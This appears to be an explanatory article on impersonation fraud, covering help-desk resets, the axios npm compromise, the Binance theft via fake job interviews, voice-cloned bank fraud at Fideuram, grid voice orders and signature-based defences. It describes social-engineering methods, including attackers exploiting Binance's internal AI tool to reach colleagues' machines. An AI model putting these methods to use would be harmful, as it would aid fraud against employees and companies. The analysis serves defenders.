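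Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services and that it had performed them reasonably. Clorox chose the excerpts and wants a court to find the agents careless, so the agents might seem more careful in the full recordings. A court can listen to the recordings to check.

According to Clorox, the intruder needed no AI. Clorox wrote in its complaint, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". A voice clone would have added little, because an agent at an outside company who serves thousands of employees doesn't know what they sound like.

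Automated calling could be a bigger threat to help desks than voice cloning. If agents skip the identity check on 5% of calls, an attacker who calls 20 times has a 64% chance of reaching at least one agent who skips it. A person might not bother to make 20 calls, but software like the ViKing system can make them cheaply. A help desk can defend itself by recording every failed attempt where all its agents can see it, although a caller may claim to be a different employee each time.

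Asking for an employee number or a manager's name would have been better than asking nothing, but an impostor can find a manager's name on a networking site and an employee number in a stolen email. Calling back the employee's registered phone is a stronger check. However, some genuine callers need a reset because they have lost that phone, and an impostor can claim the same. The agent could then call the employee's manager at a number on file to confirm the request, or have the employee come to an office with an identity card. Both take longer, and the employee may be unable to work in the meantime.

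A notice sent after the reset can shorten the intrusion, though it can't prevent it. The notice has to go to someone outside the intruder's control, such as the manager, because an email to the account that the agent has just reset would go to the intruder. Hardware keys can replace the password, but employees lose those too, and someone then has to decide whether to issue a new one.

### The axios maintainer

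The people who maintain widely used software can affect far more computers than any help-desk agent. Many programs include packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public registry. One such package, axios, lets JavaScript programs exchange data over the web. When a maintainer publishes a new version to npm, the main JavaScript registry, other people's programs may install it automatically.

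In March 2026 someone posing as a company's founder contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's later written account. The impostors invited him to a workspace on Slack, a team messaging service. The workspace had the company's branding, its channels linked to what seemed to be the company's LinkedIn posts, and its members included supposed employees and maintainers of other software.

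They then scheduled a meeting on Microsoft Teams, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere, and the attackers used it to obtain his npm login.

At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a version of axios that also installed a malicious package, and they released another about 40 minutes later. Outsiders noticed around 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another contributor then drew attention to the deleted warnings and contacted npm, which had removed both versions by 03:15.

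Techzine reports that the attack was attributed to UNC1069, a North Korean group that had previously targeted cryptocurrency companies for money. The evidence that the attackers used AI is weaker. Saayman wrote that the impostors had cloned the founder's "likeness", without saying how. Assured (2026) describes this as a deepfake used in the first approach, but a copied name and profile photo would also fit his words. The people in the Teams meeting could have been accomplices, recordings or live face swaps. Saayman compared the approach with one in a Google report on the group's use of AI and social engineering against cryptocurrency targets. The resemblance makes AI plausible in his case but doesn't prove that the attackers used it.

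Several defences against someone impersonating a chief executive would have been hard to use here. Saayman had apparently never dealt with the founder, so he had no voice to recognise, no shared memory to ask about and no phone number on file. The company was real, so he could have contacted it through its public website, but a friendly invitation to talk gives people less reason to check than an order to send money. He would also have had to check before the meeting, because once the false update appeared, he had no reason to connect it with who was on the call.

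Controls on publication can work even if no one notices the deception. If npm had required a second maintainer to approve each new version of axios, the attackers would have had to deceive or hack that person too. Companies that use axios could have protected themselves by waiting a day before installing any new version, because npm removed the malicious ones within hours. The wait works like a hold on a payment and has a similar drawback, because it also delays urgent security fixes. It also relies on someone else examining the new version in the meantime.

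### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance's report on the theft describes a campaign that began in June and included fake job interviews.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Binance attack. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and send its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets.

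In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, received a message on a recruitment site from someone posing as a project director. A supposed personnel officer held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. At some point the engineer also had a video call with the supposed chief executive, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Near the end of the second interview, the engineer was told to download an "assignment" containing malware, which ran while the engineer was setting up the files on a work computer.

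On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to get into the machines of two people who worked on the wallets, including the engineer from June. On the replacement computer they found a digital token that gave permission to install programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets by signing them.

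In the first four minutes, five wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to suspend withdrawals, but The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that this did not stop every transfer. Binance also had to work out new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, so the thieves stole an average of about $27 million a minute. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

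The deceived job-seeker never approved a transfer and, as far as the public accounts show, had no power to do so. The attackers used him to reach colleagues who had more access. A company that trains only its finance staff and senior engineers to recognise impostors would still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

The payment controls described earlier would also have had to work differently at Binance, with the signing service itself enforcing them. A rule that two people must approve each large transfer protects the money only if the service refuses to sign without both approvals, whoever gives the command. The same applies to a limit on how much can be transferred in an hour. If staff enforce these rules in a separate program, an attacker who controls the signing service can bypass them.

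### What AI contributed at Binance

None of these accounts of Binance's report mentions a cloned voice or a false face. The interviewers also had less need of them than the people who imitated Arup's finance chief. The interviewers' company did not exist, so an accomplice could have played its chief executive without any disguise.

Ori Segal runs Cybore, whose software looks for suspicious activity during Zoom calls. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the tampered software, the false recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and argues that "none of it required a model". In his view, the attack was new because the victim had an AI tool that the attackers could use.

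Attackers had used every one of those methods before, which supports his argument. But this group could still have used AI to write the recruiter's messages, supply the personal photos or help with the malware. Segal acknowledges that the public doesn't know what the false employer had prepared.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasized AI more. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents him as blaming AI for the theft, but it quotes him saying only that AI is making hacking much easier. That may be true in general without explaining this case. Zhao and Segal could both be right if AI made the attack easier to prepare but wasn't essential to it.

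The public accounts also don't explain what the attackers told Binance's AI tool to do or why it gave them a way into other people's computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the old controls gave one employee's computer too much access. If the tool accepted any command that came from an employee's computer, an intruder on that computer could have used it just as the employee could.

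A callback is little use against an invented employer, because the number on its website belongs to the impostors and the target has no older number on file. Segal notes that a false employer can have a website, a careers page and plausible LinkedIn profiles, and that a genuine coding interview also involves downloading and running unfamiliar code. He therefore recommends running the code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Malware may still run there, but it should not reach the files and passwords on the real computer. This advice deserves some weight because following it would reduce the need for products like his own.

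Candidates trying to impress an interviewer may not follow this advice, so companies also need to restrict what a work computer can run. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect people to attend interviews on company time and should control what they can download. He added that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down, because writing software involves installing and running new programs.

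Job interviews also help attackers because an employee who later becomes suspicious may have to admit to job hunting on a company laptop in order to report it. Segal had no evidence that this delayed any report at Binance, but several weeks passed between the fake interview and the use of the AI tool. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Such a promise is easy to make and could help even when the company's software has missed the malware.

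Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had warned for years about fake interviews, including by North Korean hackers. Binance itself had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so its staff faced attackers who could fail many times and keep trying.

### Spoken orders on the power grid

People in a power company's control room can control physical equipment. They do much of this through computers, but they also phone or radio one another with orders to disconnect a line or change a power station's output. How well a cloned voice would deceive them depends partly on the procedures for these spoken orders.

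The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the continent's main power grid. The current version of its standard on spoken orders, *COM-002-4*, dates from 2014, and FERC, the US energy regulator, approved it in 2015. It requires three-part communication, in which one person gives an order, the other repeats it (not necessarily word for word), and the first confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the order again. Companies must train operators in the method before letting them give such orders, and the larger grid organisations must review at least once a year how well their staff follow it.

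The standard's stated aim is to reduce miscommunication. If an operator mishears one order in 100, and the person who gave it overlooks one wrong repetition in 100, only one order in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. Repeating orders does nothing to stop an impostor, who can give a false order, listen to the operator repeat it, and truthfully confirm that the operator heard it correctly. None of the standard's seven requirements is for the operator to check who is calling.

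Another NERC standard, *CIP-012-2*, requires companies to protect the measurements that operators use to monitor and assess the grid from tampering as they pass between control centres, for example by encrypting them. But it states that a company "is not required to include oral communications in its plan". The exclusion is current. FERC approved the standard in May 2024 (*Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-012-2*), and Ahmad's *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity* gives 1 July 2026 as the date it took effect.

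A draft of NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-012-2* (2023) repeats the exclusion of speech without giving a reason. It does explain that the standard leaves out planning data because misuse of that data would not harm the grid's operation within 15 minutes. That reasoning counts against leaving out speech, because an operator can carry out a spoken order in far less than 15 minutes. The exclusion may have practical reasons, since encryption is easier to require for a fixed data link than for every phone and radio. Encrypting a call would protect only the connection, so it would not reveal an impostor who was using a genuine phone or had persuaded someone to transfer the call.

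Individual companies can go further than these standards. The switching rules of SnoPUD, a public utility in Washington State, require staff to identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are talking to, according to SnoPUD's *Communications*. The requirement covers switching orders and clearances, which tell crews that they can safely work on equipment. It addresses impersonation, but its strength depends on how staff confirm the other person's identity. Operators who work together every day may rely on recognising each other's voices, which would make a voice clone a greater threat to them than to a help-desk agent who has never heard the employee speak.

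### What a false order could do

To deceive an experienced operator, a caller would need a convincing voice and would also have to know the equipment's names, the company's way of giving orders and roughly what was happening on the grid at the time. COM-002-4 requires companies to specify the names that staff use for the equipment connecting their networks, so a caller who used the wrong name might arouse suspicion. A former employee could know all of this, and someone with access to internal documents could learn much of it.

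The operator can also compare the order with the measurements on the screen. If a caller says a line is overloaded and must be disconnected, but the screen shows a normal load, the operator has a reason to call back. The data protection required by CIP-012-2 indirectly helps against a false voice, because an impostor would have to falsify the measurements as well. The comparison is less useful at a power station, where staff see their own plant but may know little about the rest of the grid, so they often have to trust the coordinator's reasons.

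Even if someone obeyed a false order, the effect would usually be limited. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single major line or power station, so disconnecting one should not normally cause a widespread blackout. They can also reconnect undamaged equipment. The danger is greater if the grid is already under strain or if several people obey false orders at once. The most serious category of violation in COM-002-4 covers failures to repeat or confirm an emergency order that lead to instability or cascading failures. A false order during an emergency could do similar harm, and the impostor would not have to invent a reason for urgency.

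Callbacks work better in control rooms than in many offices. Operators have the numbers of other control centres, which are staffed day and night, so they can check an unexpected order within a minute or so. During an emergency even that minute may matter, and calling back about every order could itself cause accidents. A company could require callbacks only for orders that are unusual, come from an unfamiliar number or contradict the measurements. It would have to practise them in drills, because an operator who has never questioned a coordinator is unlikely to start during a blackout.

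If an impostor did call, investigators might have better evidence than in most corporate frauds. COM-002-4 accepts voice recordings as proof that staff followed the procedure, and companies that rely on recordings must keep them for at least 90 days. A laboratory could examine a recording for signs of a voice clone if somebody realised that the order was false before the recording was deleted.

NERC's standards apply only to electricity, so water companies and railways rely on other rules. Attackers can sometimes exploit weak rules without imitating anyone's voice. In August 2023 someone stopped about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting a false emergency signal over the railway's radio system, which did not check where the signal came from. Stopping a train is normally the safe response, so the drivers were right to obey. Water plant operators can often be more cautious, because when they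 receive an unexpected order to change the treatment, they can usually keep the current settings while they call the supervisor back.

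## 2026: the Fideuram fraud, the $129 million indictment and the loss figures

On 23 February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message from a number he did not know. The sender claimed to be Carlo Messina, chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, the banking group that owns Fideuram. By 25 February, Fideuram had sent €95.18 million to accounts in Portugal and Hong Kong, about four times what Arup lost in 2024. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud in September, and more details then emerged from a Milan court's seizure decree.

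### Messages to the chairman and the finance head

Molesini noticed that the number was not Messina's usual one, but the sender's familiar tone and references convinced him, according to *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which retells the decree. The impersonator wrote that Intesa was urgently buying an international bank, and that the payments had to go through Fideuram so that news of the deal would not leak. According to Il Post, which drew on Corriere della Sera, the reason given was that technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly. Either story would explain why a subsidiary was paying for its parent's deal, and a sum close to €100 million was normal for that kind of transaction.

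Someone then phoned Molesini posing as Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). The real Nastasi knew nothing about the matter.

Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Reuters does not mention a recording, a seized program or any other evidence that would show how they knew. The use of a voice clone is unproven, but it is more plausible here than in many cases because a human mimic would have had to deceive someone who knew Nastasi personally.

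The false lawyer asked for a signed confidentiality agreement. He sent a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers appeared to have signed, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. The request now seemed to Molesini to have the support of two people he knew at different organisations.

The fraudsters also contacted Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would have to arrange the payments. On WhatsApp, someone posing as the company's chief executive told him that Molesini would soon be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did get in touch, the finance head took this as confirmation.

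### Eleven transfers in three days

The first payment left on the day of the first message.

| Date | Transfers | Recipients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | Vertentarticulada, a Portuguese company | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | €47.6 million |
| 25 February | 4 | Goldspring, at the Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.6 million |
| Total | 11 | | €95.18 million |

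The sum for 24 February is the total minus the other two.

On 25 February Banco BPI, the Portuguese bank that held Vertentarticulada's account, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Reuters' sources credit Fideuram with quickly detecting the irregularities and do not mention Banco BPI. If Banco BPI's warning came first, as Williams reports, at least seven payments had gone out before anyone at Fideuram questioned them. It is unclear whether the four payments to Hong Kong left before or after the warning.

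Fideuram got back everything it had sent to Hong Kong. Another €13.1 million was still at Banco BPI, and Milan prosecutors had about that amount seized with help from magistrates in Lisbon.

Accounts differ on how much is missing. Williams and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* give about €39.5 million, while Reuters and il Giornale give about €36 million. The higher figure fits the transfers, since €95.18 million − €42.57 million − €13.1 million is about €39.5 million. Reuters' rounded figures of €95 million stolen, €53 million recovered and €36 million missing leave €6 million unexplained. The lower figure may cover only money the thieves are known to have converted into cryptocurrency, because Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) says at least €36 million was converted and is still untraced.

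Fideuram sent €52.6 million to Portuguese companies, of which €13.1 million was left at Banco BPI. The remaining €39.5 million equals the total missing, so all the missing money went through Portugal on the first two days. Three-quarters of the money sent to Portugal was out of reach after the alarm, whereas the payments from the third day came back in full. More than half of all the money transferred went to Portugal first, although Reuters and il Giornale both describe China and Hong Kong as the main destinations.

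The money also passed through accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, a Canadian transfer platform and two bitcoin wallets, according to Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026). Investigators identified one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli, by following the cryptocurrency. They traced at least $4,260, about 0.01% of the money still missing, to an online casino account in his name. They have not yet established whether he controlled the account or what part he played in the fraud.

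A man with the same name pleaded guilty in an earlier American case, in which a ring posed as executives and persuaded employees to pay for secret takeovers. A court sentenced him to 43 months in prison in 2018. Williams points out that this proves nothing about the Milan case.

Molesini is not under investigation. He resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons.

### Where a callback would have ended it

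Molesini could have stopped the fraud on the first day by calling Messina on the number he already had. The unfamiliar number alone was a good reason to do so, and the call would not have broken the secrecy demanded of him, because Messina was the one person with whom he could discuss the deal freely.

The false Nastasi's phone call gave Molesini another chance to detect the fraud. If he had hung up and dialled Nastasi's usual number or the law firm's switchboard, he would have reached people who had never heard of the deal.

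Calling back a colleague who is passing on an order only shows whether that colleague believes it. If the finance head had phoned Molesini to check the order, Molesini would have confirmed it in good faith. The finance head needed to call the chief executive who had supposedly sent him the WhatsApp message, using a number Fideuram already had.

Even a late call would have helped. A call after the first transfer would have limited the loss to €4.98 million. A call on the evening of 24 February would have stopped the payments to Hong Kong, which were recovered anyway, and might have let Banco BPI hold more of the money sent to Portugal.

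A check of the recipients' names would probably have found no mismatch, because the emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the details of both the companies and their accounts.

### Why the second person did not help

The payments involved two senior people, but the same fraudsters had deceived both of them, so their judgements were not independent.

The message to the finance head was effective because it correctly predicted that Molesini would contact him about confidential transfers, which made the sender seem to have inside knowledge. The fraudsters could make the prediction come true by deceiving Molesini. Each man's behaviour then supported the story the other had heard, and neither had any evidence from outside the fraud.

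Involving someone the fraudsters had not contacted might have helped. In October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive, about a deal that required a non-disclosure agreement. The employee contacted a supposed lawyer and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to Edelson (2026) in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. Edelson does not explain what made the department suspicious. If the impostors had never contacted the department, its staff could have judged the payment without having heard a persuasive voice or a promise of secrecy.

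### The indictment of 5 November 2026

That attempt appears in an indictment that federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed on 5 November 2026. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of helping to steal more than $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Police arrested Soall in Spain in June, Hazan in Spain in August, and Sheetrit in Britain in September. The United States has asked for their extradition. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and it was not clear whether Hazan had a lawyer, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

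Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026. It usually began with an email from someone posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential transaction. Sometimes the impostors sent a message through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign, which may have made the deal look official. They then arranged a phone or video call and imitated the chief executive's voice and, in some cases, face.

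During the call, the false chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major international firm. The lawyer was also an impostor, and eventually told the employee where to send the money. Contacting the lawyer may have strengthened the deception because it would have felt like checking the story with an outsider. If the false chief executive supplied the lawyer's number, as seems likely, calling it did not verify the story as a callback to a known number would.

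Soall allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers. He kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with wording to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). A colleague in another department could have done what the operations staff did at the New York firm.

Prosecutors have described six victims by industry and location, without naming them.

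| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

Bot Mutiny points out that these sums add up to about $31.9 million, so three-quarters of the alleged $129 million has no public breakdown. The average loss among the six is $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies would have paid. Even if "thousands" of targets meant only 2,000, that would be at most about one in 80.

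The victims' money went to accounts in nine countries, including the United States, Portugal, the United Arab Emirates and China. The group then converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds, and they quote Hazan boasting that he had laundered over $400 million in three years. That is more than three times the alleged fraud, so if the boast is true, much of the money came from elsewhere. Launderers also have reason to exaggerate to customers. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) gives the $400 million as the total since 1994, but Bot Mutiny and Edelson both report that Hazan claimed it for the last three years alone. In 2008, Hazan was convicted of conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

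The scheme resembles the Fideuram fraud. Both used a false chief executive and a false lawyer from a major firm, sent money to Portugal and China, and converted it to cryptocurrency. The period in the indictment also ends in the month of the Fideuram fraud. But these features are common, and none of the reporting connects the two cases. Fideuram's transfers were worth about $108 million, while only about $97 million of the $129 million alleged in the indictment has no named type of victim. Fideuram could therefore be among the victims only if prosecutors counted less than the full amount it sent.

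### What "super intelligence" tells us about the tools

The Justice Department announced the charges in a release whose title refers to a scheme to use "super intelligence". In the text, prosecutors shortened this to "SI" and, according to Bot Mutiny, never used the term artificial intelligence or named any tool. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The group would not have needed such an AI, since free software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and a consumer graphics card can run a live face swap.

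News organisations mostly replaced the term. The US attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, spoke of the potential of "SI technology", which one ABC News report changed to AI technology. The new term is easier to understand, but readers still cannot tell from it what program the group used or how well it worked.

Prosecutors allege that the group used the technology to imitate "voices and/or images", as quoted in McClallen (2026), *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*. That wording doesn't specify how many victims saw a false face, or whether it was live or recorded. Prosecutors have also not explained publicly how they know the voices were artificial. Their case may be stronger than the usual victim's account, because the handwritten script and Hazan's reported boast show that investigators obtained some of the defendants' own words. They may also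 have devices or recordings that they will present only at trial.

Greig writes that the group also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. The script suggests that Soall did the talking himself, perhaps through live voice conversion. He may not always have needed to change his voice, because an accounts clerk in Missouri is unlikely to know a particular London lawyer's voice. A voice clone was more useful for impersonating the chief executive, whose voice the employee might recognise.

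### One per cent of reported losses

In its report for 2025, the FBI put losses from business email compromise at $3.046 billion and attributed $30.3 million of that, about 1%, to AI. The FBI counted only complaints that mentioned AI, so the AI figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down.

The Fideuram transfers were worth three and a half times that figure, and the total in the indictment is more than four times as large, but neither is directly comparable with it. The figure covers American losses in 2025, while the Fideuram fraud took place in Italy in 2026. The alleged American scheme ran for 20 months across three calendar years and had victims abroad.

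It is still possible to estimate how much the indictment could change the American figure. Spread evenly over 20 months, $129 million comes to about $77 million for 2025. Suppose that the FBI's total already included all of this money, but that none of the victims' complaints mentioned AI. The AI share would then be

(30.3 + 77) / 3,046 = 3.5%

If the group stole the entire $129 million in 2025, AI's share of the losses would be 5.2%. Both calculations err on the high side, because at least one large victim was British and may never have complained to the FBI. The indictment is a good reason to suspect that 1% is too low, but AI would account for most of the losses only if there were many more undetected cases of this size.

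The total is also small enough for a single case to change it a great deal. One more theft the size of Arup's would have raised the 2025 figure by more than 80%. Two or three large frauds could therefore sharply raise the 2026 figure, even if the technique had not become more common.

### Why the figure may be too low

Victims can report AI only if they suspect it. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that some voices were fake still mistook about 39% of the clones for real voices. Even after discovering the fraud, an employee may tell the FBI that someone impersonated her boss on the phone without considering that the voice might have been cloned.

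AI is even harder to notice when it writes an email, translates a conversation or researches a company. Google has sued an alleged Chinese cybercrime network that, according to the lawsuit, used Google's AI system Gemini to target hundreds of thousands of Americans. The Decoder reports in *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* that the group's software kits could produce thousands of fake websites. Google runs Gemini and could see how it was used, but someone who lost money through such a website would have no way of knowing that AI had helped the thieves, and so no reason to mention it in a complaint.

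Some victims also keep quiet. The first news report of the Fideuram fraud came seven months after it happened, and when Molesini resigned, the bank cited only personal reasons. Such silence lowers the FBI's total, but it lowers AI's share only if victims of AI fraud are less likely than others to report the crime. That may be true of large companies, which have reputations to protect and are worth the effort of cloning an executive, but there is little data to test this.

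A simple model shows how much the answer depends on what victims notice. Let s be the true share of losses in which the criminals used AI, m the share of those losses for which the complaint mentions AI, and f the share of other losses for which the complaint wrongly mentions it. The FBI's 1% is then

0.01 = s × m + (1 − s) × f

Solving for s gives

s = (0.01 − f) / (m − f)

Nobody has measured m or f, so the values in this table are only illustrations.

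| Share of AI losses reported as AI (m) | True AI share if nobody wrongly blames AI | True AI share if victims wrongly blame AI for 0.5% of other losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% | 33% |

If victims report half of their AI-related losses as involving AI, the FBI's figure is nearly right. If they report only one dollar in 50 that way, criminals may have used AI to steal as much as half of the money lost to business email compromise. The true share could also be close to zero, if victims wrongly blamed AI for 1% of the losses in which it played no part.

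### Why AI's part may be smaller than it looks

Companies that complain to the FBI can mistakenly blame AI. The politicians who blamed deepfakes for the impersonations of Volkov and Klitschko were mistaken or probably mistaken.

Impostors can also take large sums without a voice clone, as the men behind the silicone mask of Jean-Yves Le Drian did. Earlier frauds in Italy cost the gambling company Sisal €5.5 million and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million. Il Giornale treats the cloned voice as what sets the Fideuram fraud apart from these.

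An earlier American case also involved a false lawyer. Jonathan Ghertler impersonated senior leaders of two Manhattan investment firms, and companies the firms had invested in lost more than $1 million. He then impersonated a partner of a global law firm in phone calls with the federal agents who were investigating him. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Recidivist Defendant Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. The office's summary of the case does not indicate that he used a voice clone.

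The U.S. Department of Justice has also announced 25 convictions in a $215 million business email compromise case, well above the total alleged in the November indictment. The announcement's headline gives the sum and the number of victims, about 1,000, but does not mention AI. Prosecutors put "super intelligence" in the title for the indictment, so they would probably have mentioned AI in this one if it had been central to the case. The average loss of about $215,000 per victim is also much closer to the 2025 average for ordinary business email compromise, about $123,000, than to the multimillion-dollar thefts in the indictment.

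Even where criminals did use AI, it may be wrong to blame it for the whole loss. The Fideuram fraud also depended on WhatsApp messages, forged papers and knowledge of who could order and arrange payments. If a scheme succeeds with probability p₁ when the criminals use AI and would have succeeded with probability p₀ without it, the share of the loss that AI accounts for is on average

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

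Suppose the cloned voice raised the fraudsters' chance of success at Fideuram from 20% (p₀) to 30%. AI would then account for a third of the €95 million, or about €32 million. If Molesini would never have agreed without hearing Nastasi's voice, p₀ is zero and AI accounts for all of it. Nobody can observe p₀ directly, but the fraudsters could have invented a lawyer whom Molesini had never met, as the thieves did in the $35 million case of 2020. Any confident speaker could then have played the part.

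Companies that sell deepfake detectors, identity checks or staff training gain from high estimates of AI fraud. Such estimates may be accurate, but a company can inflate one without lying by counting attempts that failed, extrapolating from customers who bought its product because they already had a problem, or counting the full loss from any fraud in which an email looks machine-written. The AFP survey's 7% for deepfake attempts is a share of companies, not money, so it can't be compared directly with the FBI's 1%. Including one disputed case can matter even more, since the $6.3 billion Binance theft of October 2026 was twice the FBI's total for business email compromise in 2025.

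The two sides of the dispute are partly measuring different things. Those who think the FBI's figure is too low are mostly counting every fraud in which AI played some part. They are probably right by that measure, because cheap writing and translation tools leave no trace that a victim would report. Those who think AI's role is exaggerated ask how much less criminals would have stolen without it. That amount could be a small share of all losses even if most criminals now use a chatbot, because they still need a mule account or a hijacked mailbox, however well written their emails are. AI probably contributes most to frauds like the one at Fideuram, where the victim hears a voice he knows.

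Better questions on the complaint form would narrow the range. The FBI could ask every victim of business email compromise whether they heard or saw someone they knew, and whether a recording exists. Laboratories could then test a random sample of the recordings, including those from people who never suspected AI. This would give rough estimates of m and f for phone and video fraud, but not for emails, and unrecorded calls would still go untested.

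## Proving identity with cryptographic keys

Key-based identity relies on a secret stored in a device or account rather than on voice or appearance. Anyone who hears a person's voice can record it and use the recording to clone it, but a cryptographic key lets that person prove who they are without revealing anything an impostor could reuse.

### Challenge and signature

A program on an executive's phone creates two linked numbers. The secret key stays on the phone, and the company stores the public key beside the executive's name. When the company needs proof of identity, its computer sends the phone a fresh random number, the challenge. The phone uses the secret key to turn the challenge into a signature, which the computer checks with the public key:

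signature = Sign(secret key, challenge)

Verify(public key, challenge, signature) = yes or no

A toy version of RSA, an early signature method that is still common, shows how this works. Its public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its secret key is 7. If the challenge is 4, the phone calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The computer calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the challenge. An outsider could work out the secret key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can split on existing computers.

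The challenge has to be new each time, or an impostor could replay an old signature. A perfect voice clone doesn't help, because the signature doesn't depend on the voice. The impostor has to get the phone or trick the executive into signing.

The check also works only if the company has stored the right public key. If an impostor gets his own key listed under the executive's name, the computer will accept him every time.

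### Signed caller numbers

Scammers have long been able to make a false number appear on the recipient's screen. In 2021, phone companies in the United States and Canada had to start using STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards meant to prevent this. The company that puts a call on an internet-based network signs a record of the calling number, its own name and a grade from A to C. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator.

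| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls on arrival, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | 33.8% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | 5.7% |
| C | Only where the call entered its network | 8.0% |
| No signature | Nothing | 52.5% |

The shares for the three grades come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), and the last row is the remainder. More calls arrived signed than in any earlier month the company had measured, but most still had no signature. Older phone networks can't carry the record, so a call that crosses one loses it. In 2025, phone companies signed 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band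 Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a proposal to send the record separately over the internet. Calls from abroad are another gap, and *Robocalls* (2026) reports that robocallers have adapted to both gaps.

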